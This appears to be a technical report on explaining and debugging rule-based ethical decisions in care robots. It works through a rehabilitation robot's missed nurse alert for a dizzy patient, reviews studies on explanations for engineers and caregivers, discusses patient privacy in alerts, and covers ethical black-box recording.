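- **Utilitarianism:** the action must lead to the best available outcome. Saving five lives is better than saving one, so the man may pull the lever.
- **Do no harm:** the action must not cause a bad outcome. Pulling the lever would cause a death, so the man may not pull it.

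Three of the six groups read only about pulling the lever. The other three read a contrastive version, which also explained whether the man could instead do nothing. All participants then considered a different dilemma, in which the only way to save the five people is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. They rated on a five-point scale how likely the robot was to judge that pushing him was ethical, that not pushing him was ethical, that both were, or that neither was.

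The explanations affected participants' predictions. Those who had read the deontological or do-no-harm explanation thought the robot less likely to approve of pushing the man than those who had read the utilitarian one. The deontological and utilitarian robots had both allowed the man to pull the lever, so if participants had remembered only that judgement, they would have made the same prediction for both. They must have used the reasons as well, which supports attaching a principle to each rule.

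The contrastive versions tended to have a stronger effect, but the difference was not statistically significant. Krarup and colleagues suggest that people may work out the unstated alternative for themselves, or that the shorter explanations already contained enough information. With only 37 to 44 people in each group, the study could also have missed a modest benefit.

Every group received an explanation, so the results show that people responded to the content of the explanations but not how much having one improved their predictions. The study also used a written dilemma with two options. S2 has four possible actions, so a nurse may find it harder to work out for herself why the robot rejected the other three.

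## Using the explanation to find faults in the robot

When a caregiver disputes a decision, an engineer can use the explanation record to check each part of the robot in the order in which it contributed:

1. Reproduce the decision. Load the rule-set version named in the record, enter the recorded inputs and assumed values, and run the rules again. If they produce a different action, the record is incomplete or wrong, and the engineer has to correct it before going on.
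2. Check the missing inputs. A gap points to a failed sensor or to an integration fault, in which the sensor worked but its reading never reached the rules.
3. Check the inferred facts against other evidence, such as video. An error here is a perception fault.
4. Check the rules that fired. If the facts were right and the action was wrong, a rule may be absent or may contain the wrong condition or action.
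5. Check the priorities. The right rule may exist but have lost to another rule or clause.
6. Change the suspected field, leave the others alone and run the rules again. If the action stays the same, that field was not the only cause.
7. Keep the case as a regression test, which the engineer reruns after every change to make sure that the fault has not returned.

The order matters because a wrong fact can make a correct rule look faulty. If the camera software miscounts a set of repetitions, an engineer who checks the rules first might rewrite S2 and leave the camera software unfixed.

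The engineer should also check that the robot carried out the action it chose. In the design by De Sanctis and colleagues, a separate component turns the enforcer's output into tasks, which the robot's own software performs. If the rules required an alert but the nurse never received it, the fault lies in that component or in the robot's software.

### A dizzy patient and no nurse

Suppose the patient in the exercise incident stops after seven repetitions and says, "I feel dizzy." The watch is connected, and the robot has not yet encouraged the patient. The robot now encourages the patient and alerts nobody. A relative complains, and the engineer opens the record.

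| Condition of S2 | Value | Source (constructed) |
|---|---|---|
| C₀: training time, and not exercising | true | Session schedule; camera |
| C₁: fewer repetitions than expected | true | Camera and training plan, 7 of 10 |
| C₂: already encouraged | false | Robot's log |
| C₃: physical issue | true | Speech recogniser, score 0.94 |

The first three steps reveal no fault. The rules produce encouragement again, no input is missing, and the video confirms both the count and the complaint. At the fourth step, the engineer finds that S2 was the right rule to apply and that it includes a call to the nurse. The engineer finds the problem at the fifth step, where the trace lists the call as nearly fired, with one failed condition, "already encouraged".

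An engine that stopped at the first false condition, C₂, would have left the dizziness out of the trace.

The engineer then changes one field at a time. With "physical issue" set to false, the robot still encourages the patient, so it treated a dizzy patient the same way it would have treated a healthy one. With "already encouraged" set to true, it suspends the session and alerts the nurse.

This looks like a programming error, but the engineer has to compare it with the specification first. De Sanctis and colleagues write in their summary that the last true clause takes priority, which suggests that the robot should issue an alert. But they also chose to check for physical issues only after encouragement, which suggests that it should not. Their formal model and the code they print for a rule with two exceptions both confirm the second reading, so the program did what its designers specified.

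### Two readings of one sentence

The ambiguity comes from the English. Troquard and colleagues define "φ unless ψ, in which case χ" as

(¬ψ → φ) and (ψ → χ).

In words, φ holds if ψ is false, and χ holds if ψ is true. S2 uses this construction three times, and the definition does not determine where the brackets go. There are two natural choices:

- nested: O₀ unless C₁, in which case (O₁ unless C₂, in which case (O₂ unless C₃, in which case O₃));
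- last true exception: ((O₀ unless C₁, in which case O₁) unless C₂, in which case O₂) unless C₃, in which case O₃.

For the dizzy patient, C₁ is true and C₂ is false, so the nested version gives O₁, encouragement. In the other version, the software checks C₃ first and finds it true, so the action is O₃, the call to the nurse.

Troquard and colleagues adopt the nested version and mention the other as an alternative in a footnote. Yaman, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2023) use that alternative in *Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements*. Their software translates a rule into a program that tests the last exception first. One of their rules has a firefighting drone sound an alarm when its camera starts, unless a person is nearby, in which case it goes home, unless the temperature is above 35 degrees, in which case the rule requires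 nothing. At 36 degrees with nobody nearby, their program lets the drone stay silent, whereas the nested version would require it to sound the alarm.

De Sanctis and colleagues based their notation on a language from Yaman's group but took the order of evaluation from Troquard and colleagues. A team could therefore check S2 with software in which it leads to a call to the nurse, then install S2 on a robot that encourages the patient instead.

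The next table gives the action under both readings for every patient who has stopped exercising during training.

| Fewer repetitions? | Already encouraged? | Physical issue? | Nested | Last true exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | next exercise | next exercise |
| no | no | yes | next exercise | alert nurse |
| no | yes | no | next exercise | ask |
| no | yes | yes | next exercise | alert nurse |
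| yes | no | no | encourage | encourage |
| yes | no | yes | encourage | alert nurse |
| yes | yes | no | ask | ask |
| yes | yes | yes | alert nurse | alert nurse |

The two readings select the same clause only when the true exceptions form an unbroken run from the top, which happens in four of the eight cases. In the curtain rule, they select different clauses if the user is dressed and highly distressed, but both clauses open the curtains. So a team that tested its software only on that well-known example would not notice which reading it had implemented.

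### Repairing the rule

Switching to the other reading would get the dizzy patient a nurse, but it would create a new fault, shown in the third row. Because S2 sets no time limit on earlier encouragement, a robot that had encouraged a patient once would ask at every later rest how they were, even if they had completed the set, and would never show the next exercise.

Moving the exception for physical issues to the top would not work under the nested reading either. The later exceptions would then apply only to patients with a physical issue, so the robot would encourage only those patients.

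A separate rule is safer. It could make the robot suspend the session and alert the nurse if it is training time and the patient has a physical issue. This would also cover a dizzy patient who keeps exercising, whom S2 misses under both readings. The model by De Sanctis and colleagues evaluates its rules in parallel, so the designers would have to add "and has no physical issue" to the first condition of S2. Otherwise, the robot would both suspend the session and urge the patient to continue it.

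The engineer should not make this change alone. De Sanctis and colleagues leave "severe" physical issues to the robot's mission logic (its ordinary control software) but set no threshold for severity. Their robot can alert staff when the smartwatch data are abnormal, but a patient can feel dizzy with normal heart rate and glucose. The enforcer's actions replace those the robot had planned, so the engineer should also test whether an encouragement could replace an alert the mission logic was about to send. The rule-set owner and a nurse then have to decide which component should handle dizziness. I think S2 should not rely on the mission logic to catch it, since the patient has told the robot what is wrong.

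The regression test should cover all eight rows of the table, and the people who approved the rule should write the expected actions. In their evaluation, De Sanctis and colleagues instead derived the expected result of each of their 750 test cases from the same nested semantics that the software implements. The random cases probably included patients like this one, and the test would have counted encouragement as correct for them.

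### Sorting many disputed decisions

Developers can identify a fault from a single record and compare many records to see which repair to make first. This table uses invented data to sort 40 disputed decisions by the field that was wrong.

| What was wrong | Decisions | Patient needed a nurse and none came | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | 14 | 3 | Watch disconnected (11 decisions) |
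| Inferred facts | 12 | 1 | Repetitions miscounted (9 decisions) |
| Rules fired | 5 | 0 | No rule for a patient who wants to finish early |
| Priorities | 4 | 4 | Exception for physical issues blocked |
| Action not carried out | 2 | 1 | Alert lost on the network |
| Nothing | 3 | 0 | Caregiver disagreed with an approved rule |

The priority fault should come first. Although it accounts for only a tenth of the disputes, it left an unwell patient without a nurse every time, and the administrator can load a corrected rule while the robot is running. The watch should come next because one repair would deal with 11 decisions. The miscounts mostly caused unwanted encouragement and can wait. The three decisions in the last row should go to the rule-set owner, since the engineer has nothing to repair.

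One fault can also hide another. Suppose the robot had not yet encouraged two of the three patients who needed a nurse in the missing-input cases. If the engineer fills in the lost watch readings and reruns the decisions, S2 alerts the nurse for only one patient, because the other two also need the new rule. The engineer should therefore file each case under the first wrong field in the procedure, note any other wrong fields, and rerun all 40 cases after every repair.

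The counts are seriously biased towards faults that people notice. A caregiver in the room notices an unwanted encouragement but may never learn of a call that the robot should have made. Checking a random sample of undisputed decisions would help to find the failures that nobody noticed. The sample would also show how common each fault is, which matters because nine miscounts in 300 sets would be a bigger problem than nine in 9,000.

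### Finding faults before deployment

Engineers can find some of these faults before they use a robot with patients. Yaman and colleagues translate SLEEC rules into a formal language for timed processes and run a model checker on pairs of rules that restrict the same actions. Two rules conflict if following both can lead to a point where nothing further can happen, or where only time can pass.

In one example, a rule requires a drone with a critically low battery to go home within a minute if the temperature is below 25 degrees. A second rule forbids the drone from going home for five minutes after it sounds an alarm. Each rule is sensible alone, but the model checker found a sequence in which they conflict. The battery becomes critical, the alarm sounds 13 seconds later, and the first rule's deadline arrives 47 seconds after that, while the second rule still forbids the return. This counterexample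 gives the engineer much the same information as an explanation record would, but before any robot has had to make the decision.

The same software detects redundant rules. If one rule requires an alarm when the camera starts near a person, and another requires it within two seconds, the first adds nothing.

Yaman and colleagues also checked a design for a dressing robot against four rules. The design satisfied all but one, which gives a user who abandons dressing two minutes to agree to try again before the robot calls support. An engineer had separately required the robot to call support within one minute of a fall, if the user consents. The model checker found that if a user fell and then abandoned dressing, the robot could be both required to call support and forbidden to. The rules did not conflict with each other, so only a check of the design against the rules could find this. Relaxing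 the one-minute deadline or treating the two kinds of call as separate actions could fix the conflict.

None of these checks would have found the problem with the dizzy patient. S2 is consistent and doesn't conflict with any other rule, but it gives a result that a nurse would probably reject.

Working through a rule case by case can reveal faults of this kind. The table of rules published by De Sanctis and colleagues seems to contain another in S1, which covers the start of a session. If a patient who is ready to start values privacy and the room is too warm, the robot asks for permission to keep the door open, unless it has not asked for permission, in which case it does nothing. Read literally, the rule lets the robot ask only if it has already asked, so it never asks for the first time. The exception was probably meant for a robot that *has* asked. The mistake may be only in the table,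 since the part of the formal model they print does not include S1. Their random tests could not have exposed it, because the tests set every condition at random, including "permission asked", which on a working robot depends on what the robot has done.

### Rules that users would expect

A rule set can also be free of contradictions and still lack something that users consider important. In *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, Dyoub and Lisi (2025) separate these two problems. Verification checks for structural errors, such as contradictory rules, circular rules, or a condition that no input or other rule can supply. Validation compares the rules with a reference model written with domain experts, to find rules or conditions missing from the users' point of view and results that differ from what the experts expect.

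Dyoub and Lisi's example is a care robot whose patient refuses medicine. The first version of the model uses the severity of the illness and the patient's mental condition to estimate the risk of physical harm. The robot accepts the refusal if the risk is low, tries again later if it is medium, and tries again at once if it is high. Dyoub and Lisi found no structural errors in this version.

Comparing the first version with the reference model revealed two omissions. The first version did not account for the long-term consequences of missing the medicine, and it lacked the experts' rule for trying again later when the immediate risk is low but the long-term consequences are medium or high. A robot running this version would have accepted a refusal in that situation as final, and its trace would have looked sound.

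After adding the missing parts, Dyoub and Lisi ran two reference tests. Their rules are fuzzy, so each statement has a degree of truth between 0 and 1. To get the degree of a conclusion, the software takes the lowest degree among the conditions and multiplies it by the rule's certainty factor, a measure of the experts' confidence in the rule. In the first test, "severity is high" had a degree of 0.9 and "mental condition is bad" had 0.8, so the degree for high risk was

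min(0.9, 0.8) × 0.9 = 0.72.

The experts required more than 0.70, so the model passed. In the second test, the degree of support for "try again later" had to be above 0.70, but it was only 0.64, so the model failed.

The failure is larger than Dyoub and Lisi report. The value of 0.64 comes from the first of two rules in a chain. Their formula also multiplies this value by the second rule's certainty factor, 0.8, which gives about 0.51. Even if every input had a degree of 1, two such rules in sequence could reach only 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. No patient could pass this test, so the team has to change the certainty factors or the expected value.

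The case is small, and Dyoub and Lisi had implemented only the part that estimates risk when they published it. The method also depends on the reference model, which can have gaps too. Still, having someone else review the rules does find omissions. One of the four experts interviewed by De Sanctis and colleagues proposed what became the rule for patients who complain of tiredness while exercising. A reference model written by rehabilitation nurses would probably also cover a dizzy patient.

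### Explaining faults in other parts of the robot

The ethical rules are only one part of a robot, and a caregiver who asks "Why didn't you bring it?" doesn't know which part failed. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives each part its own explainer and selects one to answer each question.

HEXAR was tested on TIAGo, a mobile robot, in a studio apartment. The robot had a task planner and four skills: navigating, speaking, asking people for help and recommending pizza recipes. The explainers used different methods. For example, one used a language model to interpret the navigation logs, and another used a causal model to work out what would have changed the result of a request for help. To select an explainer, HEXAR first checks for a failed skill or an invalid plan. If it finds neither, it uses a language model to choose an explainer from the wording of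 the question.

The group set up 20 situations, including a blocked route, a person who refused to help and a robot still plugged into its charger. Each task had three versions, with three questions about each version, so each method produced 180 explanations. One alternative method gave all the logs to a single language model. The other ran every explainer and had a language model combine the answers.

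| Method | Identified the root cause | Included a false statement | Identified the cause with no false statement | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEXAR | 97% | 7% | 93% | 1.73 seconds |
| All explainers combined | 92% | 32% | 67% | 10.05 seconds |
| Single language model | 73% | 28% | 66% | 7.86 seconds |

The combined method usually found the cause but reported it along with incorrect explanations. When the robot could not move because it was charging, the method gave that reason but wrongly added that the plan had also been wrong. An engineer who believed this would have looked for a second fault that did not exist, so extra explanations can waste time even when one of them is correct.

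HEXAR selected the right explainer in 179 of 180 cases. In the one error, the planner had left out a trip to the living room. When someone asked why the robot had not gone there, HEXAR chose the navigation explainer, which had nothing to report. This is a single case, but it resembles the faults that matter most for ethical rules. When S2 encourages a dizzy patient, no skill fails and no plan is invalid, so HEXAR would have to rely on the wording of the question to choose an explainer. The tested robot had no explainer for ethical rules. If a team added one, it would be sensible for HEXAR to consult it whenever a rule had determined the action, even if nothing had failed.

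The results come from one robot, and three of the system's developers judged the explanations. They worked independently, did not know which method had produced each explanation, and rarely disagreed. Their scores measure whether an explanation contained the known cause, but not whether it would have helped anyone repair the robot.

### Whether explanations make repairs faster

Neither the HEXAR group nor the groups behind the SLEEC tools timed engineers looking for faults with and without an explanation. De Sanctis and colleagues log the enforcer's decisions for debugging but did not test how useful the logs are. Yaman and colleagues plan to turn their model checker's counterexamples into messages that people without training in formal methods can understand, which suggests that many of the people who write the rules find the current output hard to follow.

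A controlled study would not be difficult to design. Researchers could plant known faults in a simulated robot, such as a blocked exception, a lost watch reading and a miscounted set, then give half the engineers explanation records and the other half ordinary logs. They should count wrong repairs as well as measure the time taken, because a clear but misleading trace could quickly lead an engineer to the wrong component. I expect the record to save the most time on priority faults, where the trace shows which condition blocked the right action, and the least on perception faults, where the engineer still has to review the video.

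## Explaining a decision to caregivers

A caregiver usually reads a robot's explanation to decide whether to check the patient, give the robot a missing fact, overrule it, or leave it alone. Most of the explanation record doesn't help her choose, so software that writes messages for caregivers should identify her likely next step and include only the parts of the record she needs for it.

| Next step | When it applies | What the caregiver needs |
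|---|---|---|
| Check the patient | The robot has evidence of a problem or cannot rule one out | Where the patient is, what happened, and which readings are missing |
| Supply a missing fact | A decisive input is missing and a person could find it out | The question to settle, and what the robot will do with each answer |
| Overrule the robot | The robot acted on a wrong fact, or the rule does not suit this patient | The fact or rule behind the action, what the robot will do next, and how to stop it |
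| Leave the robot alone | The facts are complete and the action is routine | Nothing, unless she asks |

### Three messages about one incident

Suppose the robot in the exercise incident has the time limit proposed earlier, so that it calls the nurse if the patient doesn't answer its question within a minute. It asked at 10:42:10. At 10:43:10 it sends this alert:

> Check Mr Lang in exercise room 2 now. He stopped mid-set and has not responded for 90 seconds. There have been no heart-rate or glucose readings since 10:38, and his condition is unknown.

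The instruction comes first because the nurse may see only one line on her phone. The message mentions glucose because the patients in De Sanctis and colleagues' scenario have diabetes, and low blood sugar can leave a person confused or unresponsive. The alert omits the repetition count, the rule and the other actions the robot could have taken. S2 needs the count, but the nurse would go to the room whether Mr Lang had done seven repetitions or six.

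Once she has seen to him, she might ask why the robot didn't call her sooner. It could answer:

> During training, I call a nurse if I know of a physical problem. At 10:42 I had no watch readings and no reply from Mr Lang, and my rules treated that as no problem. So I asked him how he was and gave him a minute to answer. If I had known he was unwell, I would have called you at 10:42.

This version mentions the robot's assumption because that assumption delayed the call. It leaves out the camera's error rate, the designers' reasons for the order of the exceptions, and the other rules that can lead to a call. She can ask about those if she wants to challenge the rule.

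The note at shift handover is for a colleague who wasn't there:

> Between 10:41 and 10:43, Mr Lang stopped after about 7 of 10 repetitions and did not reply to encouragement or to a question on the screen. The robot alerted the nurse at 10:43. The watch has been offline since 10:38, and the cause is unknown. Nurse's findings: ________. The watch needs to be reconnected before the next session.

The note leaves out almost all of the robot's reasoning. The next shift needs to know how Mr Lang was. The robot cannot report this, so the note has a space for the nurse to fill in. Her entry also gives the missing input to anyone who later reviews the decision.

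### What caregivers say about care robots

Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, surveyed 298 people with professional experience or affiliation in healthcare, 152 in the United States and 146 in Mexico and Chile. Each participant watched videos of four kinds of robot, which delivered supplies, helped patients into bed, monitored vital signs or assisted with walking. After each video, participants completed rating scales and could answer open questions about why they accepted or rejected the robot, what risks it posed and what ethical issues it raised.

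Participants' average overall ratings of the robots ranged from about 5.5 to 6.6 out of 7, although average intentions to use one were lower, at 3.5 to 4.9. Their written answers are more relevant to explanations. Participants asked who would be responsible if a robot delivered the wrong drug or malfunctioned while moving a patient, and suggested the nurse, the hospital or the manufacturer. They wanted caregivers to keep responsibility for decisions that affect patients' health, and to be able to intervene. One pointed out that supervision takes time, because someone still has to watch a robot that helps lift a patient.

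They also wanted clear guidance for patients and staff on how a robot works and what it is for, a theme that Londoño and colleagues call "robots literacy". Participants linked poor understanding to confusion, misuse and unrealistic expectations. Some of this guidance has to come before the robot makes any decision. For instance, a nurse should learn in training that silence from the robot doesn't mean the patient is well, since she can't learn this from an alert.

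The study is weaker evidence about what a message should contain, because the questions covered risks and ethics in general and the participants had only watched videos of the robots. Most of the differences between robots and between countries were small. Still, the concern about responsibility suggests that a message should make clear who has to decide next. For example, adding "Please decide whether Mr Lang can continue" to "Session suspended" shows the caregiver that the decision is theirs.

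### "But what rules?"

An earlier pair of studies tested how much detail people want when a robot departs from their instructions. In *REX*, Lee, Praveena and Mutlu (2024) recruited 162 people online and gave each one of six short stories about a household robot. In one story, a user asks the robot to put the groceries on the kitchen counter, but someone else has told it to keep the counter clear because of fresh paint. The robot puts the groceries on the table instead. Lee and colleagues call such an alternative a "repair". Every participant saw four versions of their story and judged the robot's action and explanation.

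| What the robot did | Responses that found the action appropriate | Responses that found the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with no explanation | 24.6% | 13.5% |
| Repair, naming the type of conflict | 47.5% | 58.0% |
| Repair, with the reason for the conflict | 67.9% | 83.3% |
| Repair, with reasons for the conflict and for the chosen repair | 76.5% | 93.2% |

One participant who was told only the type of conflict complained that "my request conflicted with existing rules, but what rules? Why?" A care robot could provoke the same complaint. If the room is too warm and the robot says only "A safety rule prevents the session from starting", the nurse doesn't know what to change. She could cool the room or talk to Mr Lang if the robot instead said, "The room is 27 degrees and Mr Lang wants the door closed, so I have not started the session."

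The middle column is more worrying because approval of the repair rose by 29 percentage points as the explanation became fuller, even though the repair within each story stayed the same. People may have approved more because they understood the action better, but a good explanation might also lead them to approve of a poor action. In one story, however, a robot that could not walk the dogs opened the back door to let them out, and 65 per cent of participants across the three versions with a repair thought this inappropriate.

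Lee and colleagues then had 24 people interact with a physical robot in scenarios that involved a risk to safety, a risk to privacy or a risk of extra work. When safety was at stake, most wanted the details, and several wanted the robot to stop and involve them before doing anything else. When a mistake would cause only a little extra work, participants were content with a short explanation and the option to ask for more. The households were imagined and the participants came from university mailing lists, so people on a ward might have different preferences. The results still fit the messages above, in which the robot gives the urgent facts at once and its reasoning on request.

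### When to explain, and which facts to name

If a robot explained every action, staff would soon learn to ignore it. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* proposes one algorithm for deciding when to explain and another for deciding what to include. Both algorithms draw on a survey of 33 people from academic institutions, who read about a robot doing unexpected things in a kitchen.

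The odds that a participant wanted an explanation were 3.3 times as high for each one-point increase in surprise on a five-point scale. If half the people at one level of surprise wanted an explanation, about 77 per cent would want one at the next higher level.

The participants also rated six kinds of explanation for usefulness, from 1 to 5. Explanations that gave only the robot's action averaged about 1.5, and those that gave only its overall goal about 1.6. Those that named the key circumstances behind the action averaged 4.4. Adding an unnecessary action reduced this to 4.1. Long lists of the robot's beliefs averaged 3.9, and long lists of its intentions 3.3. Leaving out relevant facts lowered ratings far more than adding irrelevant ones, at least among people who had time to read a questionnaire.

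For each action, the first algorithm stores a list of the actions that a user expects to follow it. If the robot's next action is not on the list, the robot explains it and adds it. Each user can have a separate list. The second algorithm gathers the conditions that led the robot to adopt its current plan, including those of any larger plan it belongs to. It then looks ahead for the first action that will change one of those conditions. The explanation consists of the conditions and the steps up to that action.

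In the exercise incident, the first algorithm would have the robot explain its question on the screen the first time a nurse saw that question follow an encouragement. It would then add the question to her list. If the same thing happened a week later, with the watch disconnected again, the robot would give no explanation, even though it was still assuming that the patient had no physical problem. The algorithm would also overlook a call that the robot did not make, because it checks only the actions that the robot takes. A care robot should therefore report any decision in which a missing input was decisive, even if no one would find the decision surprising.

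The researchers built both algorithms into a simulated household robot. They have not yet tested with users whether the robot explains itself at the right moments.

### Adapting to what the caregiver already knows

Nurses who work with a robot for months will not want the same explanation every week. Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues (2025), in *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions*, designed a system that shortens explanations for people who have heard them before. Its most successful version works as follows:

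1. After each explanation, a language model lists what the person should have learned, such as that obstacles can block the robot. The software stores each item with the date.
2. When the person asks a new question, a language model writes a full explanation from the robot's recent logs.
3. The software searches the person's list for related items and estimates the probability that they still remember each one. The formula is *e*<sup>−λ*t*</sup>, where *t* is the time since the explanation and λ sets how quickly they forget.
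4. If it finds any related items, a second request to the language model shortens the explanation. The cut is larger if the person probably remembers them.

For example, if λ corresponds to a 90 per cent chance that a nurse remembers something after a week, the formula gives a chance of about 64 per cent after 30 days.

The two test cases were a kitchen assistant and a robot that patrols a hospital rehabilitation unit and alerts staff to hazards, such as a patient on the floor. All staff receive the alert on their phones and can ask for an explanation. Gebellí and colleagues simulated the questions and ran each combination of topic and delay 140 times. With a moderately strict search, explanations of familiar topics were 39 per cent shorter after a week and 26 per cent shorter after a month, while explanations of new topics were only 3 to 4 per cent shorter. When the software used the whole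 list without checking for relevance, it shortened explanations of new topics by nearly 40 per cent, which would leave out information people had never received.

The moderately strict search found only about half of the relevant items. Missing an item is the better kind of error for a hospital, because a nurse who hears something twice loses only a few seconds. Gebellí and colleagues checked a tenth of the explanations by hand and found them truthful. They attribute this partly to carefully selecting the facts they gave the language model. No nurses took part, so the tests don't show whether shorter explanations help anyone.

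The list also records what the robot explained, which may differ from what the nurse took in. Shortening only background information would be safest. A nurse may already know that watches lose their connection near the lift, but she still needs to know that Mr Lang's watch is disconnected now.

An alert that goes to every phone should have the same wording for all readers, because they have different knowledge. Each nurse may also assume that a colleague has gone. Adding "Accepted by Ana, 10:44" once someone responds would let the others know that they can carry on with their work.

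### Fixed sentences or a language model

A team can write the robot's messages in advance, with gaps for names, times and readings, or have a language model write them from the record. In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) measured what a language model adds. Their robot worked with a person to inspect metal cases for computer drives. It used an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in its world and how they relate. They recorded 18 runs and had software describe how each pair of runs differed, which gave 153 comparisons at each of three levels of detail.

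The software's sentences were accurate but clumsy, such as "'Plan X' has makespan 'Plan X makespan'". A language model then rewrote each description, with instructions to make it shorter and easier while keeping its meaning. The table gives averages before and after rewriting. A higher reading-ease score means easier text.

| Level of detail | Words | Reading ease | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
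| Low | 28 → 19 | 87 → 86 | 0.71 |
| Medium | 742 → 105 | 68 → 81 | 0.87 |
| High | 1,789 → 132 | 48 → 85 | 0.79 |

*Blending Ontologies and Language Models to Generate Sound and Natural Robot Explanations* (2026), a conference summary of the work, estimates that the average high-detail description would take 12 minutes to listen to. The rewritten version takes less than a minute.

Accuracy is harder to judge from these results. The similarity score compares how often each word occurs in the two texts, ignoring common words such as "and", and reaches 1 when the counts match. Because word order doesn't affect the score, "The watch disconnected before the robot encouraged the patient" and "The robot encouraged the patient before the watch disconnected" score 1, although they put the events in opposite orders. Omissions can also have little effect. If a text contains 20 different scored words,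 each used once, deleting one, such as "possible" from "possible injury", still gives √(19/20), or about 0.97. A good paraphrase in new words would score much lower.

In the group's own example, the model first described Plan X as typical and Plan Y as atypical. When asked for a shorter version, it still called Plan X typical but left out that Plan Y was atypical. For a caregiver, the unusual case is likely to be the important one. Across all the high-detail comparisons, asking for a shorter version cut the length from 121 words to 61 and reduced the average similarity from 0.79 to 0.71.

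In *Designing Social Robots with Ethical, User-Adaptive Explainability*, Doğan, Markelius and Gunes (2026) argue that language models and similar systems learn mainly from neurotypical behaviour, so they can misread, for example, an autistic person's gaze or speech. The robot might then keep its distance and explain that the person seemed uncomfortable. The considerate wording makes the mistake harder to notice. This is a position paper without an experiment, but the concern is plausible for any robot that infers moods. Doğan and colleagues recommend that users help decide what a robot explains, when and in what form, and note that long explanations may work less well for people who are upset or overloaded.

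Fixed sentences suit alerts because S2 has four actions and only a few inputs that can be missing, so nurses could read and correct every possible alert before the robot enters the building. The group behind the inspection robot also accepts that pre-written messages can be useful in structured situations. Such messages can still omit something important. The six sentences used by Ramanayake and Nallur's medication robot, for example, had no place for missing inputs. But a reviewer can find such a gap once and fix it permanently.

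A language model is more useful for follow-up questions, which nobody can list in advance. The software should check each answer against the record before anyone sees it, which is easy for names, numbers and times. It can also require any answer about the missing call to include, word for word, the approved sentence on the missing readings. If a check fails, the robot can give a fixed answer instead.

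### What a visitor may learn

The same alert needs different versions for nurses and visitors, because the fact a nurse most needs may be one that a visitor has no right to know. For example, a nurse who reads "No glucose readings" in an alert about Mr Lang would know to consider low blood sugar, but a visitor could infer that he probably has diabetes.

| Reader | Message |
|---|---|
| Nurse, signed in | Check Mr Lang now, exercise room 2. He stopped mid-set and has not responded for 90 seconds. No heart-rate or glucose readings since 10:38. Condition unknown. |
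| Anyone who can see a locked phone | Check the patient in exercise room 2 now. Condition unknown. Sign in for details. |
| Visitor in the room | The session has stopped and I have called a nurse. I don't discuss patients' sessions with visitors, but the nurse can help you. If he looks unwell, press the red button. |

The locked-screen version removes the name and every health detail but keeps "Condition unknown", which reveals no diagnosis and stops the nurse from assuming an injury. The visitor's version leaves that out too but gives the visitor a way to help. Both versions are true, although incomplete. "Mr Lang is just having a rest" would also protect his privacy, but it might lead a visitor to ignore a medical emergency.

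Refusals can also give information away. If the robot gives its reason, as S3 requires, by saying "Mr Lang has not agreed to share this with you", it reveals a choice that his family might press him about. The visitor's version avoids this by giving the same reason for every patient. It is less helpful to a relative who needs only Mr Lang's consent, so it directs them to the nurse.

Sometimes the robot's action reveals the fact, whatever the robot says. Under another of the rehabilitation rules, when a patient asks for food between meals, the robot explains why they have to wait. If their glucose is low, it instead brings an approved snack and informs the nurse, so anyone who knows the rule can infer low glucose from the snack. Wording helps more with the rule for meals, which allows an approved alternative dish if the patient's training results permit it or if the patient is particularly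 distressed. The robot can avoid revealing the patient's mood to the whole table by saying "This is an approved alternative," which fits either reason, instead of "You seemed distressed."

A language model creates a further risk, because it can repeat anything in the text it receives. Software should remove the restricted facts before passing the record to the model, since an instruction to keep them secret may fail. Where the model runs also matters. Gebellí and colleagues sent their simulated data to OpenAI's service, while Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues ran a smaller model on a desktop computer with a single graphics card. A care home that runs the model on its own computer can answer a nurse's questions without sending Mr Lang's readings to another company.

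## Keeping records for accountability after an incident

A nurse reads the alert about Mr Lang to decide what to do in the next minute, but an investigator may read the record months later. By then, the robot may run different rules, the care home may have thrown the watch away and the people involved may disagree about what happened. The investigator therefore needs the full record, with every entry timed by the same clock and marked with the rule-set version in force. The record should include each human override, such as a stopped session or a dismissed alert. It should also show whether anyone has altered it, since the maker, the care home and the staff might each want to remove certain entries.

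### The ethical black box

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an ethical black box, the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. They called it ethical because they thought it irresponsible to deploy a robot without one. The box makes no ethical decisions, and because data flow only from the robot to the box, it cannot affect the robot's behaviour.

Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, drafted an open standard with three types of record:

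- One record describes the robot, including its maker and the name and contact details of a responsible person.
- One describes the contents of the box, including the dates of the oldest and newest entries.
- The rest hold operational data, such as motor positions, sensor readings, camera stills, sound clips, commands from users and the robot's decisions.

In the draft's example, the box stores motor and sensor values every two seconds and a camera image every ten. It also stores a user's commands, such as "Halt", as they arrive. This records overrides given directly to the robot, but a nurse who dismisses an alert on her phone sends the robot no command, so the phone software would have to report the dismissal.

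Each decision entry has a numeric code and an optional reason, but the reason should be compulsory for a rule-based robot. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) wanted the box to record the internal states of the robot's ethical reasoning before an accident. The draft has no field for the rule-set version, but makers can define extra fields and should add the version to every decision entry.

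When the box is full, it overwrites the oldest entries. One example in the draft has 400 records, which would cover about 11 minutes at six records every ten seconds. By about 10:50, the box would have overwritten its record of the loss of Mr Lang's watch at 10:38:52. The robot could lock the recent entries whenever it sends an alert, but then it would lock nothing when it wrongly fails to send one. A better design keeps the decision entries, which are small, for months and overwrites only the images and sound. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), which concerns software agents, suggests keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it if an investigation needs them. The default period also limits how long sensitive data are stored.

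Each record in the draft ends with a checksum, a short code calculated from its contents. The draft uses a non-cryptographic function, which can reveal accidental damage, but someone who edits a record can simply calculate a new checksum. A chain of cryptographic hashes gives better protection. If *r*ᵢ is the *i*th record and *H* is a cryptographic hash function, the robot stores

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ).

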